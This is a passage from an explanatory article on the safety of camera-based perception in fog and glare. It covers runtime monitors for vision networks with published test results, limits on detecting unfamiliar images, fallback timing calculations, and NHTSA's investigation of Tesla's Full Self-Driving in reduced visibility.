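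Adding a limit on the total change to the image wouldn't exclude these cases. Suppose a strip of tar appears as a line 5 pixels wide and 400 long, and differs from the road by a fifth of the full brightness range. It covers about 0.1 percent of the image. The root-mean-square change over all pixels is about 0.006 of the range, the same as random noise of 1.6 shades of grey, which a person would hardly see. A limit strict enough to exclude the line would also exclude almost every real camera image. Koopman's talk includes an example in which a network stopped recognising a bus after a change so slight that the slide shows it magnified. Researchers computed such changes deliberately, so the example doesn't indicate how often similar ones occur naturally, but it does show that a small change can be unsafe.

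Other failures in Koopman's talk depend on the surroundings. One network missed a person standing next to a light pole and another person in front of a dark vehicle. These images were not degraded, so a list of degradations would not have included the cause.

The argument from effects would be sound if the network's error depended only on the measured contrast, noise, blur and occlusion. Two images of a scene with the same four measurements would then lead to about the same error, whatever caused the degradation, but TaxiNet's trouble with the shadow is a counterexample.

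It would be enough to make the weaker assumption that no unlisted cause adds a false feature that the network treats as real for long enough to matter. Geometry can partly support this assumption. A reflection inside the lens doesn't move through the image as the road does, so software that tracks features from image to image could reject it. But a strip of tar lies on the road, so it moves exactly as a painted line would. For false edges like this, the developer would have to estimate how often new ones occur, which would again require independent observations and an agreed way of counting them.

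## Can the system recognise that it cannot see well enough?

A developer who can't list every dangerous condition in advance can still build a system that reacts when one occurs. The system needs a monitor, which checks during operation whether the model's input or output can be trusted. When the monitor rejects an image, the system switches to a fallback, such as slowing down, handing over to a person or abandoning a landing. The system's safety then depends on how many errors the monitor catches, how early it catches them, and how often it interrupts a model that was working properly.

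### What a monitor can check

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they examine. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares measured conditions, such as position, speed or visibility, with the limits in the ODD. It usually consists of simple rules, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. It misses any condition that no sensor measures and any failure inside the limits. For example, an ODD monitor that checked only weather and brightness would not detect TaxiNet's trouble with the aircraft's own shadow.

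An image monitor checks whether an image resembles the training data. It can flag smoke or a dirty lens without a rule for either, but the network may still handle an unfamiliar image correctly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. Its accuracy fell from 93.7 percent on the original images to 80.4 percent at twice the brightness, 55.2 percent at three times and 37.9 percent at four times. A monitor that rejects every image at twice the brightness discards about four correct answers for each error it stops. The network also gets about 6 percent of the original images wrong, and an image monitor would generally accept those because they resemble the training data.

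A model monitor looks for signs that the network is failing. The simplest version rejects outputs with a low confidence score, while others compare the network's internal values, called features, with those it produced on training images. A model monitor can catch an error on an ordinary-looking image, but it depends on the features the network learned. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested it on pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped. The probability that a common feature-based monitor ranked a random dog picture as stranger than a random familiar image was 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A network trained only to find runways may likewise never learn to distinguish a runway from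 a straight stretch of motorway.

Some model monitors check the output against known facts. The landing network that predicts the size of its own errors has a check of this kind, which Valentin and colleagues adapted from satellite navigation:

1. The network locates the runway's four corners in the image and predicts how uncertain each location is.
2. Software calculates the aircraft position and orientation that fit the corners best.
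3. From that position, it calculates where the corners should appear and measures the mismatch.

Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and orientation account for six, which leaves two for the check. If the errors follow the predicted normal distributions, the total squared mismatch, scaled by the predicted uncertainty, exceeds a value x with probability exp(−x/2). A threshold of 6 therefore rejects about 5 percent of good images.

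The check clearly separated ordinary predictions from ones in which Valentin and colleagues had moved the far end of the runway by 184 m. However, it can't detect errors that shift all the corners consistently, so a network that marked the corners of a parallel runway of the same size would pass. The check also becomes less sensitive if the network's uncertainty estimates are too high.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) describe a later system that examines the features directly. They divide each image into 256 patches, and their network describes each patch with 384 numbers. They break these descriptions down into 512 recurring patterns. Patterns that behave alike in all four image sources count as content, such as runway edges, and the others count as style, such as haze or colouring. The monitor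 rejects an image if the network finds too little content in it. Using only 34 of the patterns, it scored 0.96 on the scale where guessing scores 0.5. But the test set was artificial and came from simulators and satellite pictures, so the result is weak evidence about a real runway in fog.

### Three monitors on 2,212 runway images

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on the same runway detector, a small model called YOLOv5-n. They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways from LARD, the landing dataset whose ODD excludes fog and darkness. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one of 79 other runways. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70 percent of their combined area. An image with a missed runway or a false box counted as an error.

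The three monitors worked as follows:

- The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and orientation with the permitted approach cone. It couldn't check for fog, because the dataset has no weather records.
- The image monitor measured brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which expresses how varied the pixel values are. It rejected an image if any of these was extreme by the standards of the training images.
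- The model monitor used values from the last layer before the network's output. Dario and colleagues sorted the values from correct training detections into groups and enclosed each group within numerical limits. The monitor rejected detections whose values fell outside all the groups.

They reported three measures, each as a share of all images. Safety gain is the share with an error that the monitors rejected, residual hazard is the share with an error that the monitors accepted, and availability cost is the share with a correct output that the monitors rejected.

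| Monitors in use | Errors rejected | Errors that got through | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| ODD and image | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% |
| ODD and model | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| Image and model | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, so the monitors mostly caught different errors. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the three kinds complement each other. But together the monitors rejected 40.8 percent of the images. Rejecting that many at random would have reduced the errors from 20.2 to 12.0 percent of all images, and the monitors reduced them to 10.5 percent. The system was still wrong on 17.7 percent of the images that passed all three monitors, which is not much better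 than the 20.2 percent with no monitor.

Most of the benefit over random rejection came from the model monitor. Errors made up 38 percent of the images it rejected, compared with 22 percent for the ODD monitor and 21 percent for the image monitor. An ODD monitor is still useful even when it catches few errors, because it keeps the system within the conditions that its safety argument covers.

### The same images with fog, blur and noise

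In a second test, Dario and colleagues applied five types of corruption to every test image, each at three severities. They left out the ODD monitor because the corruptions didn't change the aircraft's recorded position.

| Corruption | Severity | Errors without monitors | Errors past the image monitor | False rejections by the image monitor | Errors past the model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
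| Brightness | Small | 28.1% | 4.3% | 57.2% | 21.5% |
| | Medium | 45.1% | 0.5% | 53.7% | 32.3% |
| | Large | 60.5% | 0.0% | 39.5% | 40.1% |
| Defocus blur | Small | 24.6% | 17.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% |
| | Medium | 42.1% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 32.7% |
| | Large | 61.6% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 48.6% |
| Fog | Small | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% |
| | Medium | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% | 20.4% |
| | Large | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% |
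| Frosted blur | Small | 27.2% | 22.0% | 14.4% | 22.3% |
| | Medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% |
| | Large | 40.7% | 12.4% | 43.3% | 32.4% |
| Noise | Small | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 28.0% |
| | Medium | 60.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% | 56.3% |
| | Large | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% |

In the heaviest fog, the image monitor cut undetected errors from 29.3 to 1.2 percent by rejecting almost 95 percent of the test images. The rejected images on which the detector was right made up two thirds of the test set. In five of the 15 conditions, the monitor rejected every image, which left no undetected errors but also no usable detections.

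Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable here because such corruptions are rare. The ODD also requires it, since the detector was not meant to work in fog. The same monitor would be useless on a system designed to land in fog, because it would reject nearly every image taken in those conditions.

The image monitor failed in the opposite way on medium frosted blur. It rejected 19.4 percent of these images, almost the same as the 19.1 percent it rejected before any corruption, while the detector's errors nearly doubled. This type of blur imitates a view through frosted glass by moving pixels short distances, so it probably leaves overall brightness, saturation and entropy almost unchanged. A fifth measurement might catch it, but the developer would first have to anticipate this kind of corruption.

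The model monitor caught at most about a third of the errors, under the strongest brightness change, and only 6 percent under the heaviest noise. One likely reason is that the monitor examines the boxes the detector draws, and there may be none if noise makes the detector miss the runway.

Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many correct outputs to be used in safety-critical systems. They also judged each image separately, so their results don't show how long a monitor would take to react during an approach.

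### Why most alarms can be false

Even a far better monitor gives mostly false alarms if degraded images are rare. Suppose 0.1 percent of images are degraded, and a monitor detects 99 percent of them and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the others. Out of a million images, 1,000 are degraded and cause 990 alarms. The other 999,000 cause 9,990 false alarms. So 990 of the 10,980 alarms are right, or about 9 percent. A driver who gets about ten false alarms for each real one will probably stop taking them seriously.

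Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would barely change this figure, but lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would make about 91 percent of alarms correct. The share of correct alarms also depends on when and where the monitor is used. On a misty morning when 10 percent of images are degraded, 92 percent of the original monitor's alarms would be correct. A system could therefore use a weather report to decide how much weight to give an alarm.

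At 20 images a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means one false alarm every 5 seconds. The developer can require three alarms in a row before the system reacts. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 14 hours of driving, and the requirement would delay the reaction by only a tenth of a second. But false alarms tend to persist for the same reason that perception errors do. A pale concrete wall beside the road could trigger the monitor in every image for several seconds, and requiring even thirty alarms in a row wouldn't help.

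### Limits on learning to detect unfamiliar images

There are also mathematical limits on what a monitor can learn from familiar images alone. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) considers a program that trains only on familiar images and must then detect unfamiliar ones. In the paper's theory, unfamiliar images show objects from categories absent from the training data. The task counts as learnable if a single method approaches the best available rule as the number of training images grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar images under consideration.

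Overlap between the two groups can make this impossible. The reasoning also applies to weather. Say that 10 percent of familiar images are hazy, that half of the unfamiliar images are hazy in exactly the same way, and that all other images are easy to sort. The monitor has to either accept or reject hazy images:

| Share of unfamiliar images in use | Errors if it accepts hazy images | Errors if it rejects hazy images |
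|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.5 percent | 9.9 percent |
| 50 percent | 25 percent | 5 percent |

The best choice depends on how common unfamiliar images are and how many of them are hazy. The training images are the same in both rows, so they cannot show which choice is best, however many there are. Fang and colleagues proved a general version of this result under mild conditions.

Fang and colleagues proved that detection can still be unlearnable even without overlap. A finite set of training images always leaves gaps, and the program can't determine whether a gap contains familiar images missing from the training set or unfamiliar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that this remains true even with no limit on the number of training images the program may use.

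Both groups also found assumptions that make detection learnable:

- Every unfamiliar image differs from all familiar ones by at least some known distance. The monitor can then accept any image within that distance of a training image and reject the rest.
- The groups don't overlap, and the probability of either familiar or unfamiliar images changes smoothly from one image to similar ones, within a known limit.
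- There are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar images, and for each of them a single rule comes close to the lowest possible error on both the familiar images and every kind of unfamiliar image that might accompany them.

For the first two assumptions, Garov and Chaudhuri add a condition that lets the developer calculate in advance how many training images are enough. The familiar images must also lie within a region of known size. Without that limit, the method still succeeds eventually, but the developer can't calculate beforehand how many images it will need.

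Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that monitors do well on standard test sets because those sets have such convenient properties. For example, a photograph of a frog is far from every photograph of a runway. Fog doesn't fit the distance assumption because it thickens gradually from clear air, leaving no gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. In an extended study, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues found similar limits for the score on which guessing gets 0.5, and advised against expecting any one method to work everywhere.

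A developer can avoid these limits for fog by checking whether enough contrast remains to detect an obstacle in time, which matters more than whether the image is familiar. For this reason, Guérin and colleagues argue for judging every monitor by the errors it catches. The developer can collect foggy images and train a monitor on the cases in which the detector failed, but this approach needs examples, so it doesn't help with conditions that nobody has listed.

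*Learning to Test* (2026) gives a related proof about testing the whole system. It describes two systems that behave identically in every condition seen so far, but only one of them remains acceptable in the new conditions. If a test based on the existing data wrongly fails the good system at most 5 percent of the time, it will catch the bad one at most 5 percent of the time. Knowing which new conditions will occur doesn't help if nobody has observed how the system behaves in them. Clear-weather recordings and a forecast of fog therefore can't show that a controller works in fog without a further assumption linking its behaviour in clear weather to its behaviour in fog.

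The alarm calculation uses a monitor's false-alarm rate and its detection rate. A developer can measure the false-alarm rate during normal driving, but has no representative sample of everything unfamiliar from which to measure the detection rate. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) makes this point and contrasts monitors with simple rules, whose effect engineers can estimate. In its example, half of all uses outside the permitted scope happen because the car has left Germany. If the car detects that it has left 99 percent of the time, a rule based on this check catches 49.5 percent of all uses outside the scope. A claim that a monitor has a 99 percent detection rate is meaningful only for a named condition, such as dense fog.

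### Leaving time for the fallback

A correct alarm is too late if the fallback can't finish before the danger arrives. For example, if a car enters a fog bank at 30 m/s, the visibility range might drop to 50 m. With the 20 percent contrast threshold used earlier, the car can detect an obstacle only 27 m ahead, so it can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 15 m/s or less. If the monitor takes 1 s to raise the alarm and the controller another 0.5 s to react, the car travels 45 m before it starts to brake. Slowing to 15 m/s at 6 m/s² takes a further 2.5 s and 56 m. In total, the car spends 4 s and about 100 m moving too fast to stop within its detection range.

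An instant alarm would shorten this stretch by only 30 m. To avoid it altogether, the car has to slow down before it reaches the fog. Even a perfect monitor cannot warn the car in time if it examines only the current image, so the warning must come from another source, such as a roadside visibility sensor or a vehicle ahead.

An aircraft on approach has a similar deadline. At 70 m/s on a 3-degree descent path, it loses about 3.7 m of height per second. If the monitor and the crew together take 3 seconds, the aircraft sinks 11 m before it starts to pull up. Stopping the descent with an upward acceleration of 1 m/s² takes another 7 m. An alarm below about 18 m therefore comes too late to keep the wheels off the ground, which is dangerous if the camera has guided the aircraft to one side of the runway. The aircraft reaches a height of 18 m about 340 m before its aiming point. LARD's approach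 cone continues to about 150 m, so an alarm in the last part of the cone would come too late to prevent ground contact.

The fallback must also work without the perception that has just failed. A car can't steer onto the hard shoulder if its only camera no longer shows where the shoulder is. A go-around is easier because the autopilot can climb using instruments that fog doesn't affect. But the aircraft must eventually land, and if fog covers every airport within range, it needs a way to land without the camera.

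### When stopping in fog is dangerous

Braking to a halt in the lane is an obvious fallback for a car because it needs no camera, but in fog it exposes the car to the traffic behind. Suppose a human driver approaches at 30 m/s, first sees the stopped car at the visibility limit of 100 m and takes 1.5 seconds to react. The driver covers 45 m before braking, which leaves 55 m of the 75 m needed to stop, and hits the car at about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h). Hazard lights might prevent the collision if they are bright enough to be seen from farther away.

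If the car had slowed to 15 m/s and kept moving, the driver behind would have closed the gap at only 15 m/s, and would have needed about 41 m of the 100 m to react and slow to the same speed. The car could still have stopped for an obstacle ahead, because at 15 m/s it needs 26 m to stop and can detect an obstacle at 54 m. Driving on slowly is therefore the better fallback here, provided the camera still works well enough at that speed. If mud covers the lens, the camera does not work well enough, and the car may have to stop despite the risk.

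In fog with a visibility range of 30 m, neither slowing down nor stopping is safe while other drivers continue at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The car can detect an obstacle 16 m away, so it must stay below about 11 m/s. A driver behind who sees the car at 30 m has almost no distance left to brake after reacting, and hits it with a speed difference of about 65 km/h. If the car had stopped, the driver would hit it at the full 108 km/h before starting to brake. The only good fallback is to leave the road before reaching the fog, which again requires a warning while the camera can still see the exit.

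## What do road regulators require, and what happened on the road?

A driver who has to take over from a car in fog needs a warning while there is still time to brake. Before a car goes on sale in the US, no authority checks that it gives this warning. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can then test the cars, investigate defects and order recalls. In Europe, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before it can be sold, largely under United Nations regulations.

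### Tests in the dark, but not in fog

NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 in 2024. It requires automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks, and Jalopnik gives 2029 as the year it takes effect. The 2024 text sets these test conditions, among others:

| Obstacle | Light | Highest test speed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead, driver does not brake | Daylight, at least 2,000 lux | 80 km/h |
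| Vehicle ahead, driver also brakes | Daylight, at least 2,000 lux | 100 km/h |
| Adult crossing the road | Daylight, or darkness of at most 0.2 lux | 60 km/h |
| Adult standing in the road | Daylight, or darkness of at most 0.2 lux | 55 km/h |
| Adult walking along the road | Daylight, or darkness of at most 0.2 lux | 65 km/h |

Lux measures the light falling on a surface, and 0.2 lux is roughly the light of a full moon. The car has to avoid the pedestrian in the dark with its headlights on low beam and again on high beam. The car in the earlier stopping example would need about 31 m to stop from 60 km/h, so its sensors must detect a person in the headlights from at least that far away.

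Testers don't run these tests in rain, snow, fog or smoke, or when the car would be driving towards a low sun. The reason is practical, since two laboratories can both produce 0.2 lux but would struggle to produce the same fog along a whole test track. A car could therefore pass every test and still fail to brake for anything in fog. The standard does require the braking system to detect malfunctions, including those caused by a blocked sensor, such as one with mud on its lens, and to alert the driver. However, no test checks whether the driver gets an alert in fog.

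Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, added night-time pedestrian tests in 2018. Its star ratings give manufacturers a commercial reason to do well in the dark, but a poor rating doesn't make a car illegal to sell.

### A declared detection range

UN Regulation No. 157 comes closer to defining an operating envelope. It covers systems that drive on a motorway while the person in the driver's seat does something else. The manufacturer must declare how far ahead the system detects other road users, and for a system limited to 60 km/h that range must be at least 46 m. This is enough to stop from 60 km/h after a 0.5 s delay with gentle braking of 3.7 m/s².

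The system also needs a strategy for conditions that shorten its detection range. It can block activation, hand control back to the driver or slow down. The camera in the earlier stopping example, which needs 20 percent of the original contrast, has a detection range of 46 m when the visibility range is about 86 m. In denser fog, a system with such a camera would have to use one of these strategies. The manufacturer chooses the strategy and the approval authority assesses it. The regulation prescribes no test at a fixed fog density.

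Drafts of a wider UN regulation on automated driving go further by requiring the manufacturer to describe the system's operational design domain (ODD) and to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe within that domain.

A separate regulation, No. 171, covers systems that leave the driver responsible, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the Dutch vehicle authority gave Tesla's system provisional approval in April 2026, and a vote on EU-wide approval will come in December at the earliest. China published a mandatory standard for more automated systems in July 2026. It takes effect a year later and calls for confirmatory tests by third parties.

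### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in which a car with FSD engaged had entered an area of poor visibility, from causes such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone.

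On 18 March 2026 NHTSA closed this first stage and opened a second, called an engineering analysis. It published a summary of each under the same title, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. The second stage covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, because it includes newer models, and NHTSA will also examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

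In the first stage, in 2024, the alleged defect was that the system failed to react appropriately to poor visibility. By the second stage, in 2026, the allegation had narrowed to the monitor failing to detect the problem and warn the driver. The narrower allegation is fairer for a supervised system, because a camera doesn't have to see through fog if the car reliably detects that the camera can't and hands over early enough.

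In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes of the same kind in Tesla's answers. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. NHTSA is concerned about the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated". It has not yet concluded that the cars have a safety defect.

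Even an attentive driver can do little with such a late alert. At 30 m/s, a driver who reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop, so the alert has to come at least 4 s before the car would reach the obstacle. A driver who was looking elsewhere and takes 3 s to react needs 5.5 s of warning. An alert 1 s before impact leaves 30 m, which the car covers before either driver touches the brake.

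The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. Tesla's analysis concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This is weak support for the update, because the estimate is retrospective and an earlier alert can affect a crash without preventing it. If one of the three is the crash that prompted the update, the developers also already knew about that case. Even if the nine crashes were a random sample, three out of nine would be consistent with the update affecting anywhere from about 7 to 70 percent of such crashes.

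### An envelope requested after the sale

NHTSA sent Tesla a first set of questions in November 2024, under the title NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). The second set is much more technical. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, the agency asks for figures that would "illustrate the system's operating envelope". Many of the 24 requests correspond to the premises of an envelope argument:

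| Premise | What NHTSA asks for |
|---|---|
| Engineers can measure what matters | The greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects, and its accuracy in measuring relative speed, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
| The limits are known | The conditions in which the system stays engaged, those in which it hands over to the driver, and those it cannot recognise |
| Results hold between the tested points | Tests and simulations, and comparisons between software versions |
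| Something keeps the system inside the limits | The delays between the onset of poor visibility, its recognition, the alert and the handover, and the monitor's error counts |

The maker of an automatic landing system has to supply such evidence before an authority approves the system. Tesla received the request nearly two years after the investigation began, when more than three million cars had already been sold or leased.

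The most useful answer would be the distances at which FSD can detect an object (register that something is there) and classify it (tell a lorry from a road sign). If Tesla replied that FSD can detect a vehicle at 60 m in fog with a visibility range of 100 m, the same stopping calculation would let the car drive at up to 24 m/s, or 86 km/h. NHTSA asks for the visibility range or fog density behind each figure where Tesla knows it. Without either, "60 m in fog" would not show how far FSD can detect a vehicle in denser fog.

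But the maximum detection distance can overstate how far away FSD reliably detects vehicles. If FSD detects 10% of vehicles at 60 m and 99% at 40 m, Tesla could truthfully report 60 m, but the speed limit should be based on 40 m, which lowers it to about 69 km/h. It would have been better for NHTSA to request the share of vehicles detected at each distance. Tesla may also have no such measurements. In that case, NHTSA will accept a description of how and why performance should differ from that in clear conditions, which may be based on engineering judgement rather than test data.

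The list of conditions does not include darkness. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as something the vehicle cannot clear, and says in a footnote that headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear general rain. This is sensible for the driver of an ordinary car, but it leaves out a problem for cameras, since headlights don't restore the contrast of a dark object on dark asphalt. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has described small dark animals on grey asphalt as hard to detect at night, according to *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ.

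Tesla was asked for conditions that the system cannot recognise, but it can list only those it has already discovered, perhaps by studying these crashes. In the terms of ISO 21448, the answer would cover known hazards but not unknown ones.

NHTSA also quotes Tesla's public statements and asks whether each matches what the system was designed to do and what it has done in tests. One company post claimed FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. If the ODD did include all conditions, there would be no limit for a monitor to enforce.

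### Counting the monitor's errors

Tesla has used at least two versions of the monitor, which NHTSA calls the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each, the agency wants four counts: correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases of poor visibility, and cases where the monitor correctly gave no alarm. From these it can calculate the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

The nine crashes alone don't give either rate, because they include only cases the monitor missed. If the monitor also gave timely warnings in 90 equally dangerous situations, it missed 9 percent of all such situations, but if it gave them in 9,000, it missed 0.1 percent.

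NHTSA also asks how many of the training and test examples contain fog, glare or dust. These counts matter because a system can have a high overall detection rate and still fail completely in a condition with few examples, such as dust.

Drivers dislike a car that brakes for no reason, which gives a manufacturer an incentive to make its monitor less sensitive. NHTSA asks Tesla to list the changes it has made since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, and to say whether each change also made the monitor miss more real cases. A monitor that recognises fog correctly can still fail as a safeguard if the driver doesn't notice the alert. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA also asks for the studies behind that decision.

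A camera in the cabin checks that the driver is alert by following the driver's eyes. According to Digital Trends, Tesla warns in its owner's manual that this monitoring doesn't work in poor light or when sunglasses hide the eyes. People tend to put on sunglasses when they drive into a low sun, so glare could weaken the forward cameras and the driver monitoring at the same time. Engineers therefore can't treat the two safeguards as independent.

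### The case for cameras alone

Jalopnik quotes Musk's two arguments for dropping radar. One is that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be able to drive too. It is plausible that such a system is possible, but the argument doesn't show that a given network can do this now, and people also crash in fog.

His other, more technical argument was that "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio). This can happen. If a camera system estimates the distance to a car with a standard error of 1 m, and a radar does so with an independent error of 5 m, a plain average of the two has an error of √(1² + 5²)/2, or about 2.5 m, worse than the camera alone. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared error gives 0.98 m, so even a well-designed combination gains almost nothing in clear air.

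Fog reverses the result. If the camera's error grows to 10 m and the radar's stays at 5 m, the correct weighting reduces the combined error to about 4.5 m. But the system has to detect that the camera has got worse. If it keeps the clear-air weights, the camera still counts for 96 percent of the estimate and the combined error is 9.6 m. A system with radar would therefore still need a monitor, though a sudden disagreement between the two sensors would be a useful sign that one of them is failing.

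Radar also measures closing speed directly, from the change in frequency of the echo. A camera infers it from how fast an object grows in the image. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a stationary car 1.8 m wide appears 36 pixels wide at 100 m. If the camera is approaching at 30 m/s, the car appears 37 pixels wide a tenth of a second later. Fog that blurs the car's edges makes this one-pixel change very hard to measure.

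Electrek, a critic of Tesla, reports that the company removed radar against its own engineers' advice. NHTSA has obtained a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system, and now wants the tests and internal discussions behind the document. The contents may support radar less strongly than the title suggests.

Tesla uses a technique it calls direct photon counting to address glare. According to NHTSA's summary of Tesla's April 2025 earnings call, the company presented the technique as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars.

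The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, which could help it detect small differences in brightness. A raw reading might have 4,096 levels where an ordinary picture has 256, so a difference of 0.3 percent of the full range spans 12 levels in the raw data and less than one in the picture. But raw data can't restore detail where glare has saturated the sensor.

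In fog at dusk, the random arrival of photons limits what a camera can detect. A sensor cell that collects only 100 photons has 10 percent noise, enough to hide a car that differs in brightness from the fog behind it by 7 percent. Averaging many cells would recover some of the difference but lose fine detail. By this reasoning, photon counting should help most in bright scenes that fall just short of saturating the sensor. NHTSA asks Tesla for its test results and its assessment of whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash.

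### Nine crashes over an unknown distance

To turn nine crashes into a failure rate, someone has to know how far FSD has driven in poor visibility. Suppose, purely for illustration, that cars with FSD engaged covered 3 billion miles in the period of the nine crashes:

| Share of miles in poor visibility | Miles in poor visibility | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 3 million | 330,000 |
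| 1 percent | 30 million | 3.3 million |

Human drivers in the United States had about one reported crash per 530,000 miles in the figures that Kalra and Paddock used. The same nine crashes could therefore mean that FSD in poor visibility is about 1.6 times as dangerous as the average human driver, or about six times safer. Neither comparison is fair, because the human figure covers all weather and uses a different definition of a crash. A fair comparison needs the crash rate for people driving in similar fog and glare.

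Chance adds further uncertainty, because nine observed crashes are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 over the same distance.

NHTSA asks for Tesla's monthly mileage since July 2024, divided by vehicle model and driving mode but not by visibility. Those figures would give a crash rate per FSD mile, but not a separate rate for poor visibility. An approximate breakdown by visibility should be possible, at least for glare, because the car's position, its direction and the time of day determine where the sun was, and weather records show whether the sky was clear. Fog is harder to identify because a fog bank can lie between two weather stations.

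The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not identify such crashes uniformly because of limits in its data and labelling, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. According to a letter from the office of US Senator Markey, a severe crash can also destroy the equipment that transmits data to Tesla, so its automatic reporting system receives nothing. This has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. If Tesla misses the worst crashes more often than minor ones, the record understates the harm as well as the number of crashes.

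NHTSA defines a relevant crash broadly, as any crash in reduced visibility in which FSD was engaged at some point in the 15 s before the crash began (450 m of road at 30 m/s). A crash therefore still counts if FSD hands control to the driver just before impact.

Even without a mileage figure, the crashes show that the monitor can miss ordinary glare and airborne dust on public roads, or detect them too late. This is enough to refute a claim that FSD works in all conditions, but not to decide how much driving in fog would be acceptable.

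Tesla uses the size of its fleet to make a stronger claim about rare events. One of the posts that NHTSA quotes says that the company's global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, so FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". At that pace the fleet drives about 200 million miles a day. In Koopman's hypothetical world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the fleet would meet a given kind once every 16 months on average, which is fast. But the mileage is for the whole fleet, presumably including miles that people drove themselves, and the developer learns nothing from an unusual condition unless a person or a program picks it out of the data. Tesla's trouble identifying crashes in poor visibility suggests that this may not always happen.

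### After the August deadline

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer. A week before, it asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, and NHTSA agreed (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The new deadline of 23 September applied to the details of each crash, the tests, the "Radar Saves Us" material, photon counting and the efforts to reduce false alarms. Answers on the detection distances, the conditions that the system cannot recognise and the monitor's error counts were still due in August.

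No public version of the answers appears to exist, and the most useful parts may stay secret. Companies can ask NHTSA to treat business information as confidential, and Tesla has already done so in this investigation. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) explains that one of Tesla's replies has no public version because the confidentiality request covers all of it. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) seeks the same protection for marked information on 22 reported incidents. If the distances and error rates in the answers are kept confidential, outside researchers would be unable to check them, even if NHTSA found them convincing.

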